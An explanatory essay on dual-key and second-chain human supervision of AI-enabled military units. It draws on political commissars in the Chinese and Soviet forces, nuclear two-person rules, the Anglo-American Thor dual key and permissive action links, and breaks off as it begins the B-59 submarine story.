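# Dual-Key Human Supervision of AI-Enabled Military Units

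## What a second chain of authority is

Under dual-key supervision, a military unit's commander shares power over some of the unit's actions with an official whom the commander did not choose and cannot dismiss. The official does not run operations, but may have to agree before a certain step goes ahead, may watch and report to someone outside the unit, or may be able to punish its members. Versions of this already exist. Communist parties have posted political officers to units to keep them loyal, states with nuclear weapons have required two parties to act before anyone can fire one, and many militaries seat lawyers beside the commanders who approve air strikes. A newer question is whether something similar could work for units that use artificial intelligence (AI) in combat. Their weapons may pick their own targets, and their officers may work from target lists drawn up by software.

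*Dual key* is a nuclear term, and its meaning is extended when it is applied to drones and targeting software. Strictly, a dual key exists only where an action requires the consent of two separately controlled parties. Many overseers have less power than that. The broader term, *second chain of authority*, means a line of appointment and reporting that runs beside the operational command and has power over the same unit without directing its operations.

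### One commander, one line

A chain of command is the series of commanders who pass orders down to a unit and are responsible for what it does. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets the top of the chain. Unless the President directs otherwise, the chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces in the field. That commander sets the chain below him. He also organises and employs the forces, selects subordinate commanders and staff, suspends subordinates and convenes courts-martial, which gives him a great deal of power over the people who might object to what he does.

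Armies concentrate authority on purpose. Unity of command is the principle that one commander holds authority over, and responsibility for, all forces pursuing an objective, and US Army doctrine lists it among nine principles of war. *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) quotes the doctrine's reasoning that spreading responsibility "creates misunderstandings during the stress of combat". Lim, a major in the Singapore Army with some sympathy for a second authority, sets out its critics' concerns. Two people take longer to decide than one, and if they disagree, there may be nobody to break the tie. Subordinates can receive conflicting orders or take sides, and each leader can go along with the other against his own judgment to avoid conflict. Lim replies that most military decisions are not urgent and that commanders already consult their staffs before the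 important ones. This reply works well for planning but much less well for the seconds before a weapon fires.

Armed forces also apply unity of command less strictly than the term suggests. Garrett Chandler, a US Army major, argues in the Modern War Institute's *Unity of Command or Unity of Effort?* that a single commander is only a means of getting forces to work towards the same end, and that the Army already accepts in its doctrine that multinational operations may not be able to have one. His main example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1862–63, in the American Civil War. General Ulysses Grant had to get his army across the Mississippi south of a Confederate fortress. The ships that could carry it were north of the fortress under Admiral David Porter of the navy, and neither man could give the other orders. They made a plan together, Porter's fleet ran past the fortress's guns in April 1863,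 and the garrison surrendered in July.

Vicksburg shows that divided authority does not always lose battles. But it is weak evidence about an arrangement in which one officer's job is sometimes to stop the other, because Grant and Porter each had their own forces to fight the war with, and nobody had sent Porter to check on Grant.

### What separates an overseer from a second pair of eyes

Whether an overseer belongs to a second chain depends on who appoints them, whom they report to, and what they can do.

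The captain of a drone company might respond to a bad strike by requiring two operators to agree on every target. This helps, because the second operator may notice that the truck on the screen is an ambulance. But the captain chose her, writes her appraisal and hears her objections. If he has made up his mind, she can only refuse the order, and he can replace her even if the law is on her side. Her review therefore protects against mistakes, including her colleague's, but not against a captain who is determined to strike.

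Now suppose an inspectorate in the defence ministry appoints, pays and promotes the officer in that chair, and the company needs his agreement before each launch. He can withhold it without disobeying anyone, because the captain has no authority to order him to agree. The captain can complain up his own chain of command, and the dispute then goes to whoever has authority over them both. The equipment and the number of people are the same as before, but the second person now answers to the inspectorate.

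Someone usually stands above both chains, and it matters how far up. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may assign the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, to oversee the combatant commands. This gives the Chairman no command authority and leaves the commanders' own responsibility unchanged. American law therefore already allows oversight without command, even in a force devoted to unity of command. But the Chairman's line and the commander's line meet one step up, at the Secretary. An overseer in this position can catch a commander who departs from the Secretary's wishes, but is badly placed to check the Secretary.

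Having an outside employer is not enough to create a second chain of authority either. The US State Department assigns diplomats to senior commanders as foreign policy advisers, and Lim cites them, along with military lawyers, as proof that Western officers already work under constraints from outside their profession. But if a commander is free to ignore a foreign policy adviser's advice, the adviser has no power over the unit unless they can take the matter to someone the commander cannot ignore.

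### Consent, report and sanction

The powers that overseers hold come in three sorts, and many overseers have only one of them.

Consent means that the unit cannot act without the overseer's agreement. In a coalition air campaign, for example, a red-card holder represents one member state and can refuse the use of that state's aircraft or bases for a given strike. Consent is the only one of the powers that makes a dual key in the strict sense. It can prevent a harmful act, but it slows the unit when speed matters most, because the overseer has to be present, informed and awake whenever the unit wants to act.

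In observation and report, the overseer sees what the unit does and tells someone outside it. According to Lim, a political commissar in the Chinese army gives the commander's superior a view of how the commander is performing, though he does not formally evaluate him. Reporting need not delay an operation, but it doesn't stop anything by itself. Its usefulness depends on whether the recipient wants to hear the report and can act on it.

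Sanction covers discipline, promotion and removal. The same Chinese commissars enforce party discipline among the troops. In the American system, much of this power belongs to the commander, as the list in Title 10 shows. Sanction comes after the event, but people anticipate it, which can do harm as well as good. Critics of the Chinese system complain, in Lim's summary, that a commander whose career is at risk will put himself before the unit.

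Armed forces have built second chains of authority for three purposes, and the powers an overseer needs depend on the purpose. The first is to secure loyalty to a ruler, a party or a constitution. The Chinese system exists to ensure that the army remains the Communist Party's army and does not become a national one. An overseer with this task has to know people and their opinions, which means living among them. The second is to ensure obedience to law. This is the task of the legal adviser, a military lawyer who advises a commander on whether operations are lawful and also answers to a legal service. The adviser needs to see the plan, and the intelligence behind it, before the strike. The third is to prevent accidents and unauthorised acts, which is the main aim of two-party control over nuclear weapons. This requires only a second party who is present and unlikely to make the same mistake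 at the same time.

These purposes can conflict. An officer whose job is to keep a unit loyal to a ruler will make it obey the ruler's orders even when they are unlawful. Anyone who calls for "a second chain" over a new kind of force therefore needs to specify what the chain is meant to prevent, and on whose behalf.

### Units that fight with AI

An AI-enabled unit is one whose use of force depends on autonomous weapons, AI decision-support systems, or both. An overseer's position is quite different with each technology.

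An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition (a drone that can wait over an area until it finds a target). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the V2U can operate where jamming has cut radio contact, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a human to decide on. Ukraine's Avengers platform, for example, identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People validate the targets and allocate the munitions, and Avengers does not fire weapons itself.

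With a weapon like the V2U, the last human decision may be the launch, so an overseer has to stop a bad attack by then. With Avengers, an officer still acts between the recommendation and the strike. An overseer could sit next to that officer, but the officer and the overseer would both be looking at what the software had picked out.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous is partly a matter of choice. Anduril, an American arms company, sells drones called Altius that can recognise and track targets and hunt in swarms. Judged on abilities alone, they could plausibly count as autonomous weapons. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on whether to engage, so as fielded they do not. Somebody can relax a rule that requires an operator's approval, perhaps without changing the hardware, and the authority to relax it may matter as much as the authority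 to fire.

Definitions can also be disputed. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether they are still attacking what a human chose. An overseer who had consented to the original strike would find it just as hard to say what that consent covered. These definitions date from the directive's 2023 version, and in mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

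### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate about human supervision of such systems uses the image of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three positions a human can have relative to the loop to the Pentagon's categories. A human *in the loop* selects the target or specific group of targets that the weapon may engage. This includes fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has identified. A human *on the loop* monitors a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, and can halt it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it. US policy does not prohibit weapons of this last kind.

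Ukraine's Octopus interceptor shows why forces move people from *in* the loop to *on* the loop. It destroys incoming Russian drones without a human approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. American planners expect a similar shift in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revision foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" replacing systems in which a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

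These positions describe a person's relation to the machine, not whom that person works for. The second operator in the drone company is in the loop in every sense of the phrase, but that alone does not create a second chain, which depends on the operator's relation to the commander. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Operators ordinarily work for commanders, so a force could meet that standard in full, with a careful human behind each shot, and still have nobody who was free to tell the commander no.

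Separately, Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a person added at the end of an automated process risks giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision. A person on the loop may have only a time-limited veto. Bode adds that focusing on the final step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as data preparation. This problem and a lack of independence need different remedies, because an attentive, well-trained operator may still be the captain's subordinate, and an independent inspector from the ministry may still approve whatever appears on the screen.

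An overseer can be out of the loop and still have power. Under Directive 3000.09, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, a panel of senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. These officials approve a type of weapon, but they never see its targets or how a unit uses it on a given day.

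As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public record of any armed force creating a dedicated second chain of authority for AI-enabled units. The newest large plan in the field is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September and the United States does not expect to create for another year. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes an effort to join procurement to operations and speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems, and mentions no separate overseer. The report is short and the command does not exist yet, so this omission does not settle whether it will have one. Armed forces also change their rules without announcing it, as the unpublished targeting doctrine shows.

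## Political officers and shared command

Most military overseers advise or report, but political officers have often shared command. Their record is therefore useful evidence of what happens when a commander needs someone else's agreement to fight. China has the most prominent current example. Its Communist Party put the first commissars into Red Army units in 1929, and the Red Army's successor, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), now has a political officer in every unit from the company upwards.

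### How a Chinese unit decides

PLA political officers are military officers, not civilians assigned by the party. Many of those who lead units began on the command track, so they have some experience of operations before switching to political work (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013, *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*). A political officer's title depends on the size of the unit, and each unit has a party body.

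| Unit | Political officer | Party body |
|---|---|---|
| Regiment, brigade and above | Political commissar | Party committee |
| Battalion | Political director | Grassroots party committee |
| Company | Political instructor | Party branch |
| Platoon | None | Party small group |

The party body, rather than the commander or the commissar, formally runs the unit. At regiment level and above, a standing committee of five or six leading members handles the daily work. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. They swap these posts if the commander is a former political officer, as Qiao Qingchen was when he commanded the air force.

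Lim describes the standing committee as the supreme decision-making body for all "major issues". The term covers military affairs as well as political work, personnel readiness and logistics, so the committee can decide on a plan of attack. The commander then carries out the military part of the committee's decisions, while the commissar handles party policy, discipline and political education. The commissar also looks after morale and welfare, which Western armies leave largely to their sergeants.

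The Taiwanese analyst 陳 (Chen) explains in *從中共新修訂「政工條例」* that Article 63 of the political work regulations China issued in December 2003 makes the commissar and the commander joint heads of the unit, together responsible for all of its work under the party committee. The commissar helps to draw up plans for operations, training and logistics, and signs the resulting orders. China revised the regulations in February 2021, but the authorities had not published the full text when 陳 and 莊 (2021) analysed the change in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」之*, so the current wording may differ.

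The committee makes the commissar's required signature less like a dual key than it appears. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities*, a US Army assessment from December 2025, describes a committee vote that both leaders are supposed to accept as final. A commissar who loses the vote ought therefore to sign, and if he wins, he has overruled the commander on a military question. The assessment also describes major decisions as needing consensus between the two men, which is hard to reconcile with a binding vote unless they normally agree before the meeting, as they probably do. A Chinese commander therefore needs the consent of a committee that the commissar usually chairs, which is a weaker check than a veto held by the commissar himself.

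Shared command in the PLA may be even weaker in practice. Lim cites the scholar You Ji, who argues that commissars have always been the junior partners because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the party committees. Lim considers the evidence uncertain.

Sources also disagree about how separate the commissar's reporting line is from the commander's. According to the US Army assessment, it bypasses the commander and runs to the political officer of the next higher command. *Party on the Bridge* (Quanticle, 2024), a naval blog's review of a think-tank report with the same title, describes a different arrangement in the navy. The captain and commissar both answer to the ship's party committee, which answers to the larger unit's committee. These accounts may be compatible, since a commissar normally chairs the higher committee. But the higher commander also sits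 on that committee, so a commissar's complaint about his captain goes to a group that includes the captain's superior.

The accounts of the commander's appraisal conflict more directly. According to the US Army assessment, which cites a Chinese handbook from 2003, the commissar gives no specific input to the evaluation and reports only on the commander's loyalty and adherence to party policy. Lim writes that the commissar reports on performance too, but his source is a study of the navy, so practice may simply differ between the services. Quanticle adds that the navy has no central promotion board. Higher party committees choose whom to promote, using feedback from below in which the commissar's opinion weighs heavily, so a commander has good reason to care about that opinion whatever the formal appraisal covers.

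In an emergency, a commander may decide alone, provided that he reports to the party committee afterwards and submits to its inspection. According to the US Army assessment, the political officer has the same right. No public rule defines an emergency. The political officer ordinarily takes part in giving or withholding consent, but when the commander decides alone in an emergency, the political officer can only examine what has already been done.

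### A warship closes with a foreign vessel

Suppose a Chinese destroyer is following an American one through the South China Sea, and the Chinese captain wants to move close enough to make the Americans change course.

If the captain has a day to plan a close approach to the Americans, he should take the idea to the ship's standing committee. Quanticle lists its members as the captain, the senior political officer, a deputy political officer, and the executive officers in charge of operations and logistics. They would discuss how close to go, what the fleet's instructions allow, and what to do if the Americans hold their course. A decision needs three of the five votes, so the captain and the two executive officers could outvote the two political officers, although the executive officers may not want to risk their careers by opposing the senior political officer. Usually the members talk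 beforehand and the vote is a formality.

A vote takes place only if somebody first treats the manoeuvre as a major issue. There is little public guidance on what counts as a major issue, or on what happens if the captain and the commissar disagree about whether to hold a vote. A captain who regards the approach as ordinary ship-handling can argue that the decision is his alone.

Once the committee has approved, the captain handles the approach and the commissar stands by to remind him of the party's aims. *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the navy co-produced, shows an idealized version of this relationship. A captain cannot decide whether to take his ship further out to sea to protect the civilians aboard or wait for marines who are missing ashore. The commissar explains the political importance of the civilians' safety, and the captain gives the order to move further out. The scene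 suggests that the navy wants the commissar to persuade the captain rather than overrule him.

Until recently, a third officer might have had the final say. Martinson (2023), in *Blue Water Command*, shows from Chinese military newspapers that the navy used to send a senior officer on sensitive voyages as "mission commander", and that the captain could do nothing without this officer's consent. In October 2013, the deputy commander of the frigate *Changzhou*'s flotilla, not the ship's captain, was in charge during a tense patrol close to Japanese forces in the East China Sea. The navy's party committee banned the practice for single ships in early 2018, but by Lim's account, commissars became eligible to serve as mission commanders in mid-2018. It is not clear how these two changes fit together, and a foreign navy could not safely assume that only the captain's decisions now matter.

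If the American ship turns towards the destroyer and the two will collide in under a minute unless someone acts, the captain treats the situation as an emergency. He gives his orders without calling a meeting and explains himself to the committee later. If the threat is a missile, the first person to react may be the senior watch officer in the ship's combat command post. Martinson finds that this officer has the authority to use deadly force, though in practice he would probably hand over to the captain. If the captain is out of action, the commissar may take command. In March 1988 the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* led its fight against Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef. Medill National Security Zone's *Political commissars are a mainstay of the Chinese navy* reports that he did so because the captain had fallen ill.

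A harder case falls between the planned approach and the near-collision. The Americans are not threatening anyone, but they have left a gap, and the captain has ten minutes to block their path before it closes. This is not obviously an emergency. If he acts alone, he will have to justify himself to a committee chaired by the commissar, which will have the benefit of hindsight. If he convenes the committee first, he may lose the chance. Quanticle doubts that many captains would declare an emergency when their own ship was in no danger, and this seems right. The emergency exception protects a captain defending his ship much better than one trying to exploit an opening.

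The exception extends further for submarines, because they often cannot report at all. China Brief's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command* reports that around 2010 one flotilla began putting at least three senior headquarters officers aboard every boat on a long voyage. Submarines on such voyages often carried a temporary party committee. In 2022 the deputy commissar of another flotilla restated the rule that boats in extreme conditions should deal with the situation first and report it promptly afterwards.

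Shared command also makes a ship's actions harder for outsiders to interpret. USNI News' *Political Commissars on Chinese Warships Play Crucial Role* (2020) reported that a confrontational move that looks like the work of a "rogue commander" may be a commissar's decision. An American captain who makes an agreement over the radio may assume that the Chinese captain has the authority to keep it. If the ship's committee then overrules the Chinese captain, he will appear to have broken his word. Because of this risk of miscalculation, Benson and Yang urge a better understanding of how Chinese ships make decisions in *Party on the Bridge*.

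### The Soviet countersignature

The PLA modelled its commissars on those of the Soviet Red Army. The Bolsheviks were building that army during a civil war and had few trained officers of their own, so they took on thousands who had served the Tsar. Because they did not trust these men, from April 1918 a commander's order was valid only if a commissar had also signed it.

This was a dual key in the strict sense, but the commissar's signature certified only that the order had no counter-revolutionary purpose. The commander remained responsible for whether it made military sense. A commissar who merely thought an attack unwise had to let the order through and report his disapproval to a higher level. He could block it only if he had grounds to think it treacherous. He was there to judge loyalty and might know nothing about tactics. The modern Chinese commissar's share in "all work" of the unit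 has no such limit.

Over the next 24 years the Soviet leadership went back and forth between dual and single command. By the mid-1920s more commanders belonged to the party, and army reformers argued that units fought better under one leader. Allen and colleagues describe how the army phased out its commissars under this "single-command" doctrine. A commander could either join the party or accept a political assistant with less authority than he had. In May 1937, as Stalin's purge reached the officer corps, commissars returned to every unit of regiment size and above. In August 1940, after the army's poor showing in the war against Finland, the leadership restored single command to strengthen the commanders' authority.

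That lasted eleven months, until the commissars came back in July 1941, a few weeks after the German invasion. The stated reason was that the war had added to both the commander's job and the political work in his unit. A decree abolished the commissars for the last time in October 1942, on the grounds that commanders had proved their loyalty in battle, many commissars had learned enough to command troops themselves, and the arrangement now got in the way of running the army.

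Armies do not always drop the second signature when they have to fight seriously. The Soviet leadership brought the commissars back in 1941, at the worst moment of the war, when speed and clear orders mattered enormously, because it feared that the army might give way. Its choices follow its trust in its officers at least as closely as they follow military need. The dates of these changes also do not show how much the second signature hurt the army in battle, because the Red Army collapsed in 1941 and recovered after 1942 for many larger reasons.

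In 1942, Soviet political officers lost their power of consent and became deputies to the commander, but they could still report independently and remained in the military until 1991. Quanticle notes that for most of the Soviet navy's history, the political officer ranked below the captain but reported through a separate chain of command. Taiwan later moved in a similar direction. Its commissars secured the army's loyalty to the Nationalist Party and its presidents until the government began to loosen party control in the late 1980s. Today, according to Allen and colleagues, they promote loyalty to the state, attend only the meetings that concern their own work, and may not interfere in operations.

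### Do political officers prevent coups?

Rulers install political officers chiefly to stop the army from turning on them. In *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, Matthews (2022) tested statistically whether this works, using a cross-national sample of dictatorships between 1950 and 2010. Matthews found that political officers were very effective at detecting coup plots, and so at preventing attempts, but did not help defeat coups that had already begun.

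Matthews traces both results to how the institution is built. A dictator who fears his army can create a rival armed force, such as a presidential guard, that can fight the army if it rebels, or he can place loyal officers throughout the army to listen for trouble. Rival forces are better than these officers at resisting coups but worse at noticing them in advance.

Scattering makes a plot easier to detect. Suppose a plot needs ten battalions, and the political officer in each has a one-in-five chance of hearing about it. If those chances are independent, the probability that nobody hears is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The ruler gets a warning nearly nine times out of ten, even though each officer would probably miss the plot. A plot involving more battalions is more dangerous, but it is also more likely to be detected because more officers could hear about it. These numbers are only an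 illustration, and real plotters would start with the battalions whose political officers were lazy or sympathetic.

Spreading political officers across units becomes a weakness once a coup begins. Ten officers in ten different barracks command no troops and cannot join forces, and each is surrounded by several hundred armed soldiers who already have their orders. The presidential guard, by contrast, has tanks near the palace, but it had nobody in the officers' mess to hear the plotters talking.

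It is difficult to tell whether political officers themselves prevent coups. A ruling party that can find a reliable man for every battalion is probably well organised in other ways, and might suffer few coups even without political officers. A good comparison has to separate the officers' effect from the party's. The book project *Comrade-Soldiers* adds a dataset on political officers and party cells in autocracies from 1946 to 2015, with case studies of Cambodia, Nicaragua and Grenada.

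*The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) offers indirect support for Matthews. It covers all autocratic client regimes, meaning dictatorships sponsored by a great power, from 1946 to 2010. Support from the United States, France or the United Kingdom had no association with a regime's survival, while Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse. Casey attributes the difference to the effective measures against coups that the Soviet Union imposed on its clients, while the Western powers left theirs open to overthrow by their own armies. The support for Matthews is indirect because political officers were part of the Soviet way of controlling an army, but the study does not separate their effect from that of the other measures.

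These studies measure success by whether a dictator stayed in power. They do not show whether political officers made soldiers more lawful or more careful, and there is no particular reason to expect that they did. The finding about detection and resistance probably still applies to other overseers, because it depends on where people are and what they control. An inspector who lives with a drone company is well placed to notice that something is wrong, but he is no more able than a Soviet-style political officer to stop it by force unless the drones cannot launch without him.

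### Which of Lim's replies hold in combat

Lim wants Western forces to consider commissars for a different reason. He thinks American commanders in Vietnam and the Middle East won battles without achieving the political aims of their wars. A political officer might have helped them connect the fighting to those aims, and might have explained the purpose of the war to the troops better than the commanders did. Lim defends the principle of shared command against its critics, but he does not propose copying the Chinese system.

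His reply on delay combines the emergency exception with his point that most decisions are not urgent. A unit could have two leaders when there is time and one when there is not. He concedes that the Chinese idea of an emergency is too vague to make the changeover smooth. The reply works for a ship under attack, since the captain simply acts, but only by removing the overseer from the decision. The overseer therefore cannot be a safeguard at that moment, and any protection has to come from what the two leaders agreed beforehand or from the commander's expectation of an inquiry afterwards. The vagueness is also hard to fix, because a broad definition lets a commander escape oversight whenever he likes, while a narrow one brings back the delay.

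To deal with deadlock and confused orders, Lim suggests that the two leaders put their decisions in writing and agree in advance how to settle disputes. He adds that disagreement can be useful, because a second opinion can catch an error that one commander would have made alone. This is reasonable at headquarters days before an operation, but in a firefight the written guidance goes out of date and there is no time to consult whoever settles disputes. The leaders can agree beforehand that one of them will prevail, but then they do not have equal authority during the fighting.

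The objection that shared command diffuses responsibility gets the weakest reply. Lim compares the commander and commissar to a father and mother, and argues that a child is better off with two parents despite the risk that each leaves things to the other. This concedes the objection but claims that the benefits outweigh it. Officers inside the PLA have taken the problem more seriously. 陳 quotes a complaint from a Chinese political-work journal in 1989 that under dual leadership the people who decide are not responsible, and the people who are responsible do not decide. Other critics protested that "collective" leadership had become rule by one voice, with the commissar placing himself above the committee. After an unlawful or disastrous attack, an investigator needs to know who chose it, and a committee vote makes it easier for each member to deny responsibility. The problem is worse in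 combat, where records are poor and decisions are made quickly.

Critics also fear that a watched commander will stop taking risks. Lim cites the precedent of lawyers and foreign policy advisers, and adds that armed forces are political instruments anyway. That is a good defence of the commissar's legitimacy, but a commander who fully accepts politicians' right to supervise him can still become timid when the supervisor beside him influences his next promotion.

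The best evidence comes from the navy's mission commanders, who were senior naval officers rather than commissars. Martinson's Chinese sources complained that captains lost agility because they needed approval for anything important, and that young captains did not develop. On submarines, the captain was reduced to something like a watch officer. The navy also ran short of mission commanders, and a force that needs a trusted second person in every unit can only fight with as many units as it has such people. China Brief cites senior submarine officers who spent an average of 90 to 110 days a year at sea on other captains' boats, and one deputy flotilla commander asked how headquarters could accompany every boat into a war.

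An enemy can also attack the shared command arrangement, which Lim does not discuss. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* recommends that American forces aggravate tensions between Chinese commanders and their political officers and slow the party committees' decisions. The PLA has rules meant to limit delays and is exploring the use of artificial intelligence to speed up its decisions. Nobody knows how well any of this would work in a large war, since China has not fought one since 1979.

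Lim's design leaves out much of what critics object to. He would place political officers only at brigade or regiment level and above, where political judgment matters more than it does to a company taking a hill. They would rank one step below the commander, who would have the final say, and they would not police the troops' opinions. This removes the deadlock and most of the delay, and leaves responsibility with one person. But the commander would no longer need the political officer's consent, which puts Lim's officer roughly where the Soviet political officer stood after 1942. Whether the officer could still check a commander would depend on who employed him. Lim mentions civilians on temporary postings, career specialists like military lawyers, and ordinary officers who alternate between command and political posts, but does not choose between them.

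## Two-party control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have built the second consent into equipment, so that a weapon will not launch or will not explode until two parties have each acted. The Soviet commissar's countersignature, by contrast, was a written rule that a bold commander could ignore. Nuclear forces use these physical controls to meet two requirements known as always/never. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, error or a disobedient crew.

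Each extra person or code that a launch requires makes an unauthorised explosion less likely, but may also be unavailable when a launch is ordered. The two-person rule, the dual key and the coded lock handle this trade-off differently, mainly because they place the person or code providing the second consent at different distances from the crew.

### Two officers under one command

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

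The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes how an American missile crew would have applied the rule at Delta One, an underground launch control centre. (EWO stands for Emergency War Order.) The two officers would hear a coded order over a loudspeaker and check that it was authentic. They would then open a small red safe above the deputy commander's panel, and each would take a key and insert it into their own console. The lock was on the launch controls, both keys were in the room with the crew, and an officer consented by turning a key.

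This protects against one officer who has lost his mind, taken a bribe or misread a message. Two officers who agree can defeat it, and so can one who successfully threatens the other. It offers even less protection against a bad order from above, because both officers belong to the same service, one is the other's superior, and once they have authenticated the message, both are under orders to turn their keys. The second officer therefore checks the first, like the second operator in the drone company, but does not answer to a separate chain of command.

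### Two governments and the Thor missile

Britain and the United States shared a dual key from 1959 to 1963, when the Royal Air Force operated 60 American-made Thor missiles, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead. Britain owned and manned the missiles, as a government minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983), while a small American force had custody of the warheads.

Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, trace the arrangement to an agreement of February 1958 that required both governments to decide jointly on any launch. British ministers had a political motive for wanting a visible veto, because the opposition was attacking them over how little control they had over American nuclear operations in Britain. During the talks they asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" of missiles on American bases.

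Launch orders would have come through two separate chains of command. The American order went from Strategic Air Command through an American air division to the squadrons, and the British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. At the missile, an RAF officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. By refusing to turn his key, the British officer could therefore prevent the launch, while the American officer could only prevent the warhead from exploding.

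Consent added little time to the launch, because the crew turned the keys at the end of a 15-minute countdown, after raising and fuelling the missile. They could also pause the countdown with eight minutes to go, or with two minutes to go if the missile was already fuelled. The governments could keep deliberating while the crews worked.

The American veto was weaker than the British one. Only one American took part in each launch, surrounded by an RAF crew. Twigge and Scott find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, but think it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed a missile alone. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed one by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that devising ways round the dual key was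 "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses.

Thor also shows how the "never" half of always/never can reduce readiness. The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles. Preparing a missile would then have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at Lakenheath, a base in eastern England, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main Thor bases. With the warhead already fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the decision in May 1960 was to fit the warheads. American custody then meant little more than holding one key. A briefing for the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, pointed out the absurdity that an ally with the other key could claim "exclusive custody" on the same grounds.

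A joint decision also requires both governments to be reachable. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Bomber Command during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, remembered that neither the Air Ministry nor Strategic Air Command answered his calls, but his senior staff officer remembered continuous contact with both.

### From weak custody to coded locks

On the European mainland, American custody of nuclear weapons was often a weaker control than a dual-key system. The United States wanted its allies' aircraft to be able to take off quickly with the weapons, and documents in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* describe attaching them to foreign aircraft on alert as "necessary" for this purpose. Some weapons, such as the Genie air-to-air rocket, would have been flown out of American custody as soon as war seemed near.

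The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published notes on an official's visit to allied bases in April 1962. The visitor found that at air force sites where weapons were already mounted, the American custodians accounted for the weapons but did not control who entered the fenced areas. The custodians were there to keep the weapons under American control, but they relied on local allied personnel, the people most able to take the weapons, to deal with intruders. The allies even helped to enforce the two-person rule on the Americans.

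The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied fighter-bombers. In 1960 two of its consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, looked into a device called a permissive link. According to a later committee hearing published by the National Security Archive, committee members toured NATO sites late that year and recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy committed the government to buying such devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered weapons for American as well as allied forces, so distrust of allies was not the only motive. Another worry, according to OpEdNews, was that front-line commanders might fire on their own initiative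 if a larger conventional force overran them.

The device, later called a permissive action link, is a coded switch inside the weapon that blocks the circuits needed to arm it. With an early version that Agnew demonstrated to the committee, two custodians connected a decoder by cable and turned its knobs to enter a four-digit code. Each custodian held part of the code. An authority above the unit keeps the code and gives consent by releasing it. Until then, the people guarding the bomb cannot set it off, even if they have complete physical control of it. They can still refuse to use the bomb after the code is released.

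The earliest permissive action links were little more than locks that someone with enough knowledge and time might have bypassed. Later designs encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, and can wreck the weapon if someone tampers with it. A code can still leak, or a headquarters can release it early for fear of losing contact with its forces. The lock also does not restrain whoever legitimately holds the code. It gives the top of a chain of command more control over the bottom, so it creates a second chain only if a different organisation holds the code.

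Coded locks were introduced gradually, and the Thor missiles in Britain never had them. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to fit the locks to its Minuteman missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

### What happened aboard B-59

The most famous story of an officer withholding consent to a nuclear launch comes from the Soviet submarine B-59, but the evidence that he had a formal veto is poor. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines set out for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo of about 15 kilotons. On 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, American forces kept B-59 underwater and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature aboard was above 45°C, and men were fainting.

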